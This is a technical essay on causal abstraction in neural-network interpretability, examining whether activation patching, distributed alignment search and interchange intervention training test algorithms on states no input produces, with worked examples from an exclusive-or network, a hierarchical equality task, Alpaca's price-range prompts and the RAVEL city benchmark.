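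*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) turns the second commenter's suggestion into a method. It assigns different inputs to different causal models, and can leave some inputs to a model with no internal structure, which is trivially faithful because it doesn't describe the network's interior. The strength of a hypothesis is the number of inputs it explains with a structured model at a given level of faithfulness. If all four pairs of bits count, the claim that X₂ drives the output can cover only (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the claim that X₁ drives it covers all four, so the true claim is stronger. If only the two original inputs count, the claims are equally strong. Stating the condition shows readers where the explanation may fail, but it doesn't help an investigator choose between X₁ and X₂.

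The author holds that this choice has a correct answer even if X₁ and X₂ never differ. In M, we can find the answer by reading three equations. A trained network's equations are also known, but there are too many to read this way, so investigators depend on tests. If they use only runs on the allowed inputs, they can't find out which of the two variables the output depends on.

### Why fully reachable states add no new outputs

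The same limitation applies to any network that we can split at a layer, because patching the layer into a fully reachable state only reproduces the output of an ordinary run. In symbols, let f be the part that turns an input x into the layer's state h, and let g be the part that turns h, and nothing else, into the output. If an allowed input x′ produces the patched state h′, the output of the patched run is

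g(h′) = g(f(x′)),

which is the network's ordinary output on x′.

If we replace g with any function that agrees with it on the reachable states, every test limited to those states will therefore give the same result. The readouts max(0, O − A) and |O − A| are interchangeable in this sense, and so are the four functions of X₃ and X₄ in the table.

These tests can still refute some hypotheses. An algorithm that gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs will fail, and so may one that gives the right answers but is wrong about where the network stores its intermediate results. Suppose the network that adds x, y and z holds x + y at one location and z at another. Copying the first location from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 3, 5) gives 14, as an ordinary run on (4, 5, 5) would. If the first location held x alone and the second held y + z, the result would be 4 + 8 = 12, so the test refutes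 that hypothesis.

That refutation depends on f, the part of the network before the patch. The experimenter could have reached the same conclusion by recording both locations on ordinary runs and noticing that the first always contains x + y. Patching may be quicker, but it provides no evidence about g beyond what ordinary runs provide.

Counting only reachable states removes much of the reason for intervening. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2021 that interchange interventions improve on probes, which are small models trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A probe can succeed on activations that the network never uses. For example, a probe could predict the output perfectly from X₄ on both allowed inputs. Copying X₄ alone shows that it has no effect, but this requires a mixed state. An experimenter who rules out mixed states cannot tell X₄ from X₃, so patching is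 then no better than probing.

### Why a transformer needs the condition at every position

The argument assumes that the patched layer is g's only input. If information from the base can reach the output by another route, the patched run may combine it with layer values that a different input would produce, and the output may not match that of any ordinary run.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, patching one activation vector leaves many such routes open. The model keeps a separate vector for each position in the text, roughly one per word. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the standard formula for computing these vectors. Write h(l, i) for the vector at layer l and position i, and leave out a rescaling step. Then

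a(l, i) = h(l − 1, i) + Attn(h(l − 1, ≤ i)),

h(l, i) = a(l, i) + MLP(a(l, i)).

The first line contains the attention step, which reads the previous layer's vectors at position i and at every earlier position. The second line applies a small network to position i alone.

The experiments in that paper copy a vector from a run in which the model reasons step by step into the last position of a run in which it answers the same question directly. A real prompt produced the copied vector, but the next layer combines it with vectors from earlier positions, which still come from the direct-answer prompt. The patched run would be equivalent to an ordinary one only if a single prompt could produce the vectors at all positions of that layer together.

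Even that would guarantee only the model's prediction for the next word. The model computes each later position from the bottom layer upwards. Below the patched layer, attention still reads vectors computed from the base prompt, so the new position's activations may differ from those that would follow the other prompt.

Mishra and colleagues prove a related result about steering. If a steering vector makes the activation at one position exactly equal to the activation that a different prompt would produce, the two activations at the next position almost surely differ. The theorem does not apply directly to patching, because it assumes that the same vector is added again at the next position. But patching one position creates a similar mismatch between a vector from one prompt and a history from another. Since patched states in language models are hardly ever fully reachable, a rule that accepted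 only fully reachable states would exclude nearly all patching research and make the remaining experiments redundant.

### Interchange abstraction

Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction requires each activation value to come from a real run, but different values may come from different runs. It therefore allows more than the states that a single input produces, but not arbitrary activation values.

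The definition starts from a hypothesis that assigns a group of network variables to each high-level variable. The groups may not overlap, and a function τ translates the values of each group. The experimenter chooses a base b, any number of sources s₁, …, sₙ, and a set Sⱼ of high-level variables for each source. These sets may not overlap or contain inputs. Write G(Sⱼ) for the network variables that the hypothesis assigns to Sⱼ. For every possible choice, the definition requires

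τ(L(b; G(S₁) from s₁, …, G(Sₙ) from sₙ)) = H(τ(b); S₁ from τ(s₁), …, Sₙ from τ(sₙ)).

On the left, the experimenter patches the network L and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the inputs and then makes the matching swaps in the high-level model H.

If there are no sources, the equation requires the two models to agree on ordinary runs. They must therefore agree on the source runs, so it makes no difference whether the experimenter copies values from the high-level source runs or translates the values found in the network. This lets Lorenz and Tull treat their definition as a restricted form of constructive abstraction. One reason they give for the restriction is that an investigator may be unable to check arbitrary values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls a similar restriction "input-restricted" abstraction and describes it as the notion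 practitioners typically use.

The hypothesis that the output copies X₄ fails the definition when the two inputs are always equal, provided that X₃ and X₄ belong to different high-level variables. Two possible bases, two sources for X₃ and two for X₄ give eight cases. M outputs the bit from the source of X₃, while the hypothesis predicts the bit from the source of X₄, so they disagree in the four cases where those bits differ. The hypothesis that the output copies X₃ succeeds in all eight.

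However, the post's own M\* still passes. Its mistake concerns the inputs, which the definition does not let anyone patch. Its only intermediate variable is Y₂, and the post's translation groups X₃ and X₄ together under Y₂, so the experimenter always copies both from the same run. The definition requires agreement only when values are mixed between groups. A less detailed hypothesis is therefore tested on fewer mixed states, and merging variables can remove a test the hypothesis would otherwise fail.

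Interchange abstraction also does not cover values that no allowed input produces. In the exclusive-or network with the extra unit N = max(0, A − O), every source run gives N = 0, so a hypothesis could include any claim about the effect of N = 1 and still satisfy the definition.

The definition also does not distinguish states that are missing because the list of inputs is short from states that the network's structure rules out. It requires agreement when X₃ = 0 and X₄ = 1, a state that M would enter without intervention if (0, 1) were added to the list. It also requires agreement when A = 1 and O = 0, which no pair of bits can produce. The puzzle gives a reason to test the first state, because a hypothesis that fails there will also make a wrong prediction about a possible input, but that reason does not apply to the second.

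## The hierarchical equality network: patching from several sources in distributed alignment search

In the exclusive-or network, copying A = 1 into a run where O = 0 puts both the network and the hypothesised algorithm into a state that no input produces. In the hierarchical equality task, by contrast, ordinary inputs produce every combination of values of the algorithm's two intermediate variables. But patching a trained network from several sources may still create activations that no input produces.

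### The task and the network

The input is a list of four objects, x₁ to x₄. The task is to determine whether the questions "are x₁ and x₂ the same?" and "are x₃ and x₄ the same?" have the same answer. Psychologists have long used this task to test reasoning about relations. The obvious algorithm stores the answer to the first question as E₁ and the answer to the second as E₂, then compares the two.

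| Input | E₁ | E₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, B) | same | same | yes |
| (A, A, B, C) | same | different | no |
| (A, B, C, C) | different | same | no |
| (A, B, C, D) | different | different | yes |

Stanford NLP's tutorial *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* works through an interchange on this algorithm. The base (B, B, C, D) gives E₁ = same and E₂ = different, so the output is "no". The source (A, B, C, C) gives E₁ = different. Copying that value into the base run makes E₁ match E₂, so the output becomes "yes".

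In 2023, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the task, with three layers of ReLU units, which output 0 whenever their input is negative. Each object is a list of random numbers. With four numbers per object, the network receives 16 numbers and has 16 units in each layer. After training on 1.92 million examples, it made no errors, even on objects it had never received. It therefore can't be relying on a memorised list of objects, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it computes E₁ and E₂ along the way.

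### How distributed alignment search copies a variable

The experimenter could look for a group of units that stores E₁ and another group that stores E₂. But one unit may help to represent both variables, in which case no such groups exist. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in the layer instead of units. It uses a rotation R, a matrix that re-describes the layer in new coordinates without changing lengths or angles. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. The experimenter assigns some coordinates to E₁, others to E₂, and leaves any that remain unassigned. A two-source intervention then has five steps:

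1. Run the network on a base b and two sources, s₁ and s₂, and record the layer's activations in each run.
2. Multiply each of the three lists of activations by R to get the new coordinates.
3. Take the coordinates for E₁ from s₁, the coordinates for E₂ from s₂, and the unassigned coordinates from b.
4. Multiply the combined list by R⁻¹ to turn it back into activations.
5. Write these activations into the base run and let the later layers compute the output.

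Let h(x) be the layer's activations on input x. Let P₁ be the projection that keeps the coordinates for E₁ and sets all others to 0, and let P₂ and P₀ do the same for E₂ and for the unassigned coordinates. The patched activations are

ĥ = R⁻¹( P₀R h(b) + P₁R h(s₁) + P₂R h(s₂) ).

With k variables and k sources, the formula has k such terms plus the one for the base. To change only E₁, the experimenter uses one source and takes the coordinates for E₂ from the base as well.

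A random rotation would be unlikely to work, so DAS trains R. For each choice of base and sources, the correct answer under the high-level model is "yes" if E₁ on s₁ equals E₂ on s₂, and "no" otherwise. DAS adjusts R by gradient descent to bring the patched network's output closer to this answer, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The experimenter chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable in advance, although a later version, Boundless DAS, learns the number of coordinates.

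### A worked example with two units

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden units,

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.

| Input (p, q) | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
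| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Suppose the experimenter assumes that H₁ stores p and H₂ stores q. Copying H₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm predicts "true", because p is now 1 and q was already 1. The network matches the algorithm in 30 of the 32 possible ways to copy one unit from one source, an IIA of 93.75%.

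Rotating the layer back by 20 degrees gives the coordinates

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂, Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂,

and substituting the formulas for H₁ and H₂ shows that Y₁ = p and Y₂ = q. Copying Y₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) now gives Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 1. Rotated back, these are H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, and the network outputs "true", as predicted. The two-source version works in the same way. With (0, 0) as the base, Y₁ = 1 from the source (1, 0) and Y₂ = 1 from the source (0, 1) produce the same activations and the same output. The IIA is 100%.

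The copied unit led to a wrong prediction in the state H₁ = 0.60, H₂ = 0.94, which no input produces. Copying Y₁ or Y₂ always results in a state that some input produces, because the coordinates are p and q themselves and all four pairs of bits are allowed. So in this network, the right rotation removes both the unreachable states and the errors.

### The hypotheses and their scores

For the equality network, Geiger and colleagues compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. One stores both E₁ and E₂. Another stores only E₁ and computes the rest in the final step. The third stores only the identity of x₁. For each model, they trained rotations on 640,000 examples, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no", so guessing would score about 50%. For the two-variable model, they chose at random in each example whether to copy both variables from two sources or a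 single variable from one source. The one-variable models needed only one source.

The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 units per layer and eight coordinates per variable, using the best of three training runs:

| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ and E₂ | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| E₁ only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of x₁ | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The two equality answers can be changed separately in the first layer but not in the third, as expected if the network combines them between those layers, since the last layer needs only the final answer. No layer supports the hypothesis about the identity of x₁. To test whether the coordinates found for E₁ were storing x₁, the researchers trained another rotation inside them. The result was 51%, so the subspace seems to hold the equality answer rather than x₁ itself.

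Without a rotation, the results were much worse. A search through groups of neighbouring units reached 60% in the first layer for the model with E₁ and E₂, and the assignment of units closest to the learned rotation reached 73%.

The 90% for "E₁ only" is probably too low. A rotation that lets an experimenter change E₁ and E₂ separately also lets them change E₁ alone, so if both rows come from the same trained network, a rotation with a score near 100% must exist for E₁. Gradient descent failed to find it in three attempts. A low IIA can therefore result from a failed search even when the network has the variable.

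### Reachable answers and unreachable activations

For any two sources, some input produces the combination of values that they supply. For example, if s₁ is (A, B, C, C) and s₂ is (D, D, F, F), the intervention sets E₁ to "different" and E₂ to "same". The input (A, B, F, F), which takes its first pair from s₁ and its second pair from s₂, produces those values. The values of E₁ and E₂ are therefore always jointly reachable, so the high-level model never enters an impossible state.

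In some networks the activations are reachable too. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues built a network for the task by hand, with three possible shapes as objects. Four units in its first layer depend only on the first pair of objects, and the other four only on the second pair. If the experimenter copies the first group from (A, B, C, C) and the second from (D, D, F, F), the layer is in the same state that (A, B, F, F) produces. There are 81 inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. The network matches the algorithm in all of them. But every patched state is fully reachable, so the tests provide no evidence about the later layers beyond what 81 ordinary runs would.

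Training does not have to produce such a clean division. A unit in a trained network can respond to all four objects, and the coordinates that DAS assigns to E₁ may also depend partly on the second pair. If they do, the state patched together from the two source runs can differ from the state that the combined input produces, even though E₁ and E₂ have the right values.

Patching rotated coordinates can also push individual units outside their range. Suppose two ReLU units have activations (3, 0) on the base and (1, 1) on the source. A 45-degree rotation gives coordinates proportional to their sum and difference. Copying the sum from the source while keeping the difference from the base requires activations that sum to 2 and differ by 3. These are 2.5 and −0.5, but a ReLU unit cannot output a negative number. DAS therefore guarantees separate reachability for the coordinates but not for the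 units.

Here too, whether a mixed state is reachable depends on which inputs are allowed. If the first layer's 16 × 16 weight matrix is invertible, then for any positive activations, some list of 16 numbers produces them. But the first two objects in that list need not be exactly equal, even if they were equal in the source that supplied E₁. Suppose the intervention sets E₁ to "same" and E₂ to "different", and the network outputs "no", as predicted. If the list that produces this state has two unequal pairs, the correct answer for it is "yes", so the network is wrong. The network could make this mistake and still pass the interchange test perfectly, because pairs of almost equal objects practically never occur among the task's inputs.

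### What a second source adds

An experimenter can test the two variables in four ways, which differ in where the three parts of the layer come from:

| Intervention | E₁ coordinates | E₂ coordinates | Unassigned coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy E₁ from one source | s | b | b |
| Copy E₂ from one source | b | s | b |
| Copy both from one source | s | s | b |
| Copy both from two sources | s₁ | s₂ | b |

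*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* observes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Using two sources often adds nothing, even though it looks like the most demanding choice.

If E₁ and E₂ take up the whole layer, no coordinates are left over for the base. A two-source intervention then produces the same state as copying E₁ from s₁ into an ordinary run on s₂. This is the case for the perfect score above, because eight coordinates for each variable account for all 16. The interventions described as two-source in that setting mix only two runs and could have been one-source interventions. With fewer coordinates per variable, the base does contribute:

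| Units in the layer | Coordinates per variable | Coordinates from the base | IIA in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 14 | 88% |
| 16 | 2 | 12 | 97% |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| 32 | 2 | 28 | 93% |
| 32 | 4 | 24 | 97% |
| 32 | 16 | 0 | 99% |

The experimenter also doesn't need a second source if one input produces both sets of copied coordinates, because both can be copied from that input. In the equality task, such an input always exists if the coordinates encode only the answers "same" and "different". Two sources create a new state only if the coordinates encode more than these answers and no single input produces both sets.

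Copying both variables at once can still reveal a problem that copying them one at a time does not. Let E₁ and E₂ be 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", and add a unit B that is 1 only if both are 1. Suppose the network's output is

1 − |E₁ − E₂| − max(0, B − E₁ − E₂),

where 1 means "yes". On every input the last term is 0 and the output is correct. It also stays 0 if the experimenter changes only E₁ or only E₂, because B = 1 requires a base where both are 1, and one of them remains. But if the experimenter changes both to 0 and leaves B at 1, the last term is 1 and the output is 0, although the algorithm predicts 1. If the four combinations of answers are equally common, this happens in one of every 16 two-source interventions, for an IIA of 93.75%. A single source with two unequal pairs would also expose it, provided that the experimenter copies both variables from it.

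If a failure appears only when the sources are separate, it must depend on all three parts of the layer coming from different runs. Suppose each part also stores the shape of x₁ (a triangle, square or pentagon), and the network works correctly as long as at least two of the three stored shapes match. With one source, two parts always come from the same run, so their shapes match and every test succeeds. With two sources, all three shapes can differ. If the shapes are equally common, this happens in 2/9 of the interventions, and the IIA could fall to 78%. If x₁ could have only two shapes, at least two of the stored shapes would always match, and adding a second source would not reveal any failures.

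The published scores only loosely limit how common such failures can be in the trained network. The IIA was 97% with two coordinates per variable in the 16-unit layer, but this figure combines one-source and two-source interventions. If half of the interventions used two sources, the network could have failed on as many as 6% of those and on none of the others.

Geiger and colleagues' other experiment provides a better example of a state built from three runs. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi", and a negation in both sentences reverses which one follows from the other. The algorithm has one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, DAS found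 256 coordinates for each variable, with an IIA of 100%. The vector has 768 coordinates, so the remaining 256 came from the base. The researchers patched only one position in the text, so the vectors at every other position also came from the base.

### What a high score shows about the mixed states

DAS selects a rotation based on whether the network gives the predicted answers in the mixed states that the rotation creates. A high IIA therefore shows that some rotation creates mixed states with the right effects, but not that these states resemble those the network enters on its own, since the training objective doesn't favour such states.

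An investigator can't tell the two situations apart from the score either. The network that computes "p and q" has an IIA of 100% after the rotation, and all its mixed states are fully reachable. The exclusive-or network with the readout max(0, O − A) also has an IIA of 100%, although one of its mixed states is unreachable. To find out which situation applies, the investigator has to compare the patched activations with ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues do this for a language model in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and find that DAS moves its activations away from their natural distribution.

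The more freedom the search has, the weaker the evidence a high score provides. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 independent angles, too few to memorise 640,000 examples, so the perfect score must reflect some regularity in the network. But that regularity might not have come from learning the task. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which answered the equality task no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Large random networks have so many directions that some happen to change the output in the required way. Non-linear alignment maps, which later researchers tried on the same task, give the search even more freedom.

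Despite this freedom, the search for a linear rotation in a language model often fails. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in column addition in two differently trained versions of a language model. The intervention was supposed to swap the carry between two problems and so change one digit of the answer. On new problems, it produced exactly the predicted answer in only 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. Scores were about as low on the problems used for tuning, so the search had not found a rotation that worked even on those.

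### Training the network on its mixed states

DAS fits a rotation to a network whose weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the weights instead. The experimenter chooses in advance which units should store which variable, then trains the network until interventions on those units have the predicted effects. In each training step, the experimenter performs an interchange intervention with one source, compares the output with the algorithm's answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The patched output depends on both the base run and the source run, so each run contributes a correction to the weights below the patched units.

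When an experimenter applies DAS to an ordinary network, nothing in the network's training has determined how it should respond to a mixture of activations from several runs. Interchange intervention training trains the network on such mixtures, though they may still be states that no input produces.

One of the 2022 experiments shows that interchange intervention training can also affect ordinary behaviour. The input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the digit at the top left determines which of the other three the network should report. Training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the two bottom positions had similar gaps. A network with standard training answered 99% of the training images correctly but none of the test images, which contained the missing digits. Interchange intervention training raised accuracy on the test images to 94% and IIA on them from 21%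 to 95%.

The improvement required more than ordinary interchange interventions. No training image had a 1 at the top right, so no source could supply the activations for a 1 there, and combining separately reachable values was not enough. The researchers therefore also copied activations between positions, for instance from a 1 at the bottom left to the top right. Without these extra copies, test accuracy was 0.09%. Rearranging the digits in the images worked almost as well, with a test accuracy of 91%, so new inputs alone provided most of the benefit.

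New inputs had a different effect in an experiment with BERT on a harder sentence-comparison task. Adding sentences recombined from other examples gave almost perfect accuracy, but the IIA remained very low. So a network can answer recombined inputs correctly without storing the algorithm's variables where the experimenter wants them. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%, but this is evidence only about the retrained network and does not show that the original network used the algorithm.

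### One source at a time in current work

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) use the multi-source formula in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. They gave language models short texts, such as one that refers to a technician as "they" and then a customer as "she", followed by a sentence about the technician with the pronoun missing. They tested three mechanisms that might determine which pronoun the model produces: retrieving the pronoun used for the technician, repeating the most recent pronoun, and following a gender stereotype about the occupation.

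The paper gives the DAS formula with a sum over several sources, but each intervention uses one base and one source. The researchers trained a separate rotation for each mechanism, in a layer chosen for that mechanism. They found that all three mechanisms could influence the pronoun, and that a weighted combination of them closely predicted the models' choices, with a similarity between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is perfect agreement. To fit the weights, they copied complete activation vectors without rotating them.

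These one-source tests show that each mechanism's subspace can change the answer, but not that an experimenter could set all three mechanisms independently in one run, since rotations trained separately may share directions. Trinley and colleagues found signs of such sharing when they tried each rotation on data designed for the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rotation trained for remembered pronouns scored 94% on the data meant to isolate stereotypes, higher than the 81% scored by the rotation trained for stereotypes. They concluded that these two mechanisms behave like one overlapping subspace and that only recency is clearly distinct.

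A multi-source test would directly address whether the mechanisms share a subspace. It would need one rotation with a separate set of coordinates for each mechanism, and would copy the remembered pronoun from one text, the most recent pronoun from another and the stereotype from a third. If two mechanisms share a subspace, no such rotation could give both of them the right effects.

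## Price limits and city facts: when the algorithm's own values cannot occur together

In the equality task, ordinary inputs produce every combination of E₁ and E₂, so an interchange never puts the algorithm into an impossible state. Other algorithms have variables that constrain each other. A price can be below a given range or above it, but not both, and a city in France cannot be in Asia. If an experimenter swaps one such value between two runs, the algorithm can have a combination of values that no input produces, however the network stores them.

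### The price-tagging task

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters. Each prompt tells the model to answer yes only if something costs between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gives an amount, such as 3.50 dollars. All prices lie between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The two limits are 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider ranges. With gaps of this size, it answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

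The researchers compared four algorithms. All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers cannot show which one it uses.

| Algorithm | What it stores before answering | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the amount is high enough | 90% |
| Both limits | Whether the amount is high enough, and whether it is low enough | 86% |
| Midpoint | The price halfway between the limits | 70% |
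| Price range | The two limits together, as one variable | 72% |

To find the variables, they developed Boundless DAS, which learns how many coordinates each variable gets, because trying every possible number separately would be impractical for a layer with 4,096 of them. The method keeps the rotated coordinates in a fixed order and assigns variable j the stretch between two movable boundaries, bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁. The coordinate at position k has the weight

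mⱼ(k) = σ((k − bⱼ)/β) · σ((bⱼ₊₁ − k)/β),

where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 inside the stretch and close to 0 outside it. During training, each patched coordinate is a blend of the source value, with weight mⱼ(k), and the base value, with the remaining weight. A large β blurs the boundaries so that gradient descent can move them. The researchers lower β from 50 to 0.1 as training proceeds, and round all weights to 0 or 1 for the final evaluation. Only then does the procedure copy values unchanged. Before that, a coordinate may hold an average of two runs that no input produces, so the values are not even separately reachable. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the coordinates.

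The scores for the two algorithms that check limits are about as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. With a random rotation, the IIA is about 50% for these two and about 60% for the others. A rotation trained on the limits 5.49 and 8.49 also worked for the limits 2.51 and 5.51, with an IIA of 95%. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca compares the amount with each limit and combines the results.

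In the price-range algorithm, combining the limits from one prompt with the amount from another always describes a possible prompt, so impossible states did not contribute to its low score. The midpoint algorithm can produce impossible combinations. For example, a source with limits of 0.00 and 2.50 has a midpoint of 1.25. If the base's limits are 7.50 apart, combining that distance with the source's midpoint implies a lower limit of −2.50, which no prompt contains.

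### Too low and too high at once

Let L be the statement that the amount is at or above the lower limit, and U the statement that it is at or below the upper limit. The algorithm with both limits answers yes if L and U are both true. Another algorithm answers yes if L and U are both true or both false.

| Amount | L | U | Yes if both hold | Yes if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | false | true | no | no |
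| Between the limits | true | true | yes | yes |
| Above the upper limit | true | false | no | no |
| None | false | false | no | yes |

The two algorithms differ only in the last row. They give the same answer for every price, so ordinary prompts cannot distinguish them, but an interchange with a single source can.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a base with limits 2.50 and 7.50 and amount 1.50, and a source with limits 3.50 and 8.50 and amount 9.50. L is false on the base and true on the source. Copying L into the base run makes both statements true, and both algorithms predict "yes". An amount between the limits produces the same pair of values.

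If the two prompts are exchanged, the base amount, 9.50, is above its upper limit, so U is false. The source amount, 1.50, is below its lower limit, so L is false. Copying L into the base run makes both statements false, as if the amount were too low and too high at once. "Both hold" then predicts "no" and "agree" predicts "yes". The same happens if the experimenter copies a false U into a run where the amount is too low. It also happens in the algorithm that stores only L, because its last step still compares the base amount with the upper limit.

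The base and source can each be below, between or above their limits, which makes nine pairings. When the experimenter copies L, the impossible state occurs only if the base is above its limits and the source is below its limits. Without this pairing, the two algorithms get the same IIA, whatever the network does.

Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), a web page introducing the method, mentions an assumption that the intermediate variables are independent and describes the rotated coordinates as useful for that assumption. The coordinates are at right angles, so an experimenter can set them separately. But L and U are not independent, because U must be true whenever L is false.

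### How many tests used the impossible pair

Wu and colleagues generated random pairs of prompts for each algorithm but do not report how many pairs made both statements false. The code in a related tutorial, *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* (Wu, Du and Pimentel, 2023), gives an indication. It first chooses the expected answer, with equal chances of "yes" and "no", and then chooses at random among the pairings that lead to that answer. Four pairings lead to "yes" and five to "no". The impossible pairing is one of the five, so it makes up 1/2 × 1/5 = 10% of the examples. The original experiments used one source per intervention, while this code draws two for each base, so the share in those experiments may have been different.

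If the share was also 10%, we can work out how well "agree" might have scored on the same tests. Let q be the share of tests that use the impossible pair, and let x be the share of all tests that use this pair and end in "yes". "Both hold" counts the tests in x as failures, while "agree" counts them as successes and counts the rest of q as failures. On all other tests the algorithms make the same prediction. Assuming that the network always answers yes or no,

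IIA(agree) = IIA(both hold) − q + 2x.

Wu (2023), in *Boundless DAS*, a tutorial that repeats the lower-limit experiment, reports an IIA of 96% on 1,000 new examples, for a model that answered 92% of ordinary prompts correctly. With q = 10%, the possible scores are:

| Experiment | IIA for "both hold" | Possible IIA for "agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, Wu and colleagues | 90% | 80–100% |
| Both limits, Wu and colleagues | 86% | 76–96% |
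| Lower limit, Wu's tutorial | 96% | 86–94% |

The scores in the original paper are therefore consistent with "agree" fitting Alpaca better than "both hold". Alpaca's mistakes on ordinary prompts explain little of the shortfall, because testing only prompts it answers correctly raised the IIA for both limits from 86% to just 88%. The tutorial's result, however, supports "both hold". Only about 40 of its 1,000 tests failed, so at least 60 of the roughly 100 impossible ones must have ended in "no".

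However, the training examples presumably included the impossible pair, with "no" as the target, so the search would have favoured rotations that give this answer. Wu and colleagues did not train a competing rotation with "yes" as the target. An experimenter could avoid the problem by leaving the impossible pair out of training and using it only for testing.

Even then, the network could answer "no" without having learned anything about prices that are too low and too high at once. Suppose the later layers add a weight u if L is true and a weight v if U is true, and answer "yes" if the sum is greater than a threshold t. To answer ordinary prompts correctly, they need u + v > t, u ≤ t and v ≤ t, so u and t must be positive. If both statements are false, the sum is 0, which is below t, and the answer is "no". Any network that combines the two results by weighted addition will therefore match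 "both hold" in the impossible state. A "yes" would show that the later layers do something more complicated. The test does provide information about how the later layers work, as it did for the readouts max(0, O − A) and |O − A|, but only for a case that the prompts never present.

### Two copies of one result

Boundless DAS found L at more than one position in the text. To test what happens when two of these copies disagree, Wu, Du and Pimentel patched positions 75 and 80 in one layer from two sources, intending L to be true in one source and false in the other. They report that the network relies on the earlier position, though they caution that more tests are needed to establish this. However, their published code does not create the disagreement. It selects an opposite case for the second source but never uses it, so L has the same value in both sources, and only the answer expected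 for position 80 is reversed. The network would therefore seem to follow position 75 whichever position it relied on, and the experiment does not show which one it uses.

The algorithm has only one variable for L, which can't be true and false at once, so it makes no prediction for a state in which the copies disagree. If base and source have different values of L, an ordinary one-source patch at one position can create such a state, because it leaves the copy at the other position unchanged.

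The code for this experiment also leaves out every base above its upper limit. Under "both hold", the answer for such a base is "no" whether L is true or false, so two conflicting copies of L would predict the same answer. Under "agree", the answer would depend on L. Excluding these bases assumes "both hold" and removes the cases that could count against it.

### Limits in reverse order

L and U can't both be false because every prompt gives the lower limit first. If a prompt instead asked whether 5.00 dollars is between 8.50 and 3.50 dollars, the amount would be below the first number and above the second. L and U would then both be false without any intervention, if L means "at or above the first number" and U means "at or below the second number".

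Most people would probably answer yes, since 5.00 lies between the two numbers. "Agree" also gives yes. With the limits in either order, it gives yes inside the range and no outside it, except for reversed prompts where the amount exactly equals a limit. "Both hold" gives no for every reversed prompt. A model that has learned to ignore the order of the limits could therefore be using "agree", which makes it more than an artificial alternative.

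If the network uses the numbers in the order given, adding reversed prompts to the allowed inputs makes false values of L and U jointly reachable, and ordinary answers can then distinguish the two algorithms. The combination was missing only because the inputs included no such prompts. If the network instead works out which number is smaller and compares the amount with that one first, L and U can't both be false on any prompt. Arithmetic then rules out the combination, and L and U, understood as truth values, violate Woodward's condition of independent fixability.

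### Facts about cities

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures whether interpretability methods can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Its largest part covers 3,552 cities and six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

In one example, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter copies the subspace that is supposed to hold the continent, at the last token of the city's name, and expects the model to answer "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same copy for the base prompt "People in Paris speak" and expects the answer to remain "French". The *cause* score is the share of tests in which the copied attribute changes as intended. The *isolation* score is the share in which another attribute keeps its value, averaged over the other attributes.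 The benchmark's overall score is the mean of the two.

A perfect score requires the model to treat Paris as a French city in Asia. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country entails its continent, though not the reverse. They also justify interchange interventions on the grounds that these set a representation to values "it could actually take on". The continent copied from Tokyo is such a value, but the intervention combines it with France, a country it never occurs with.

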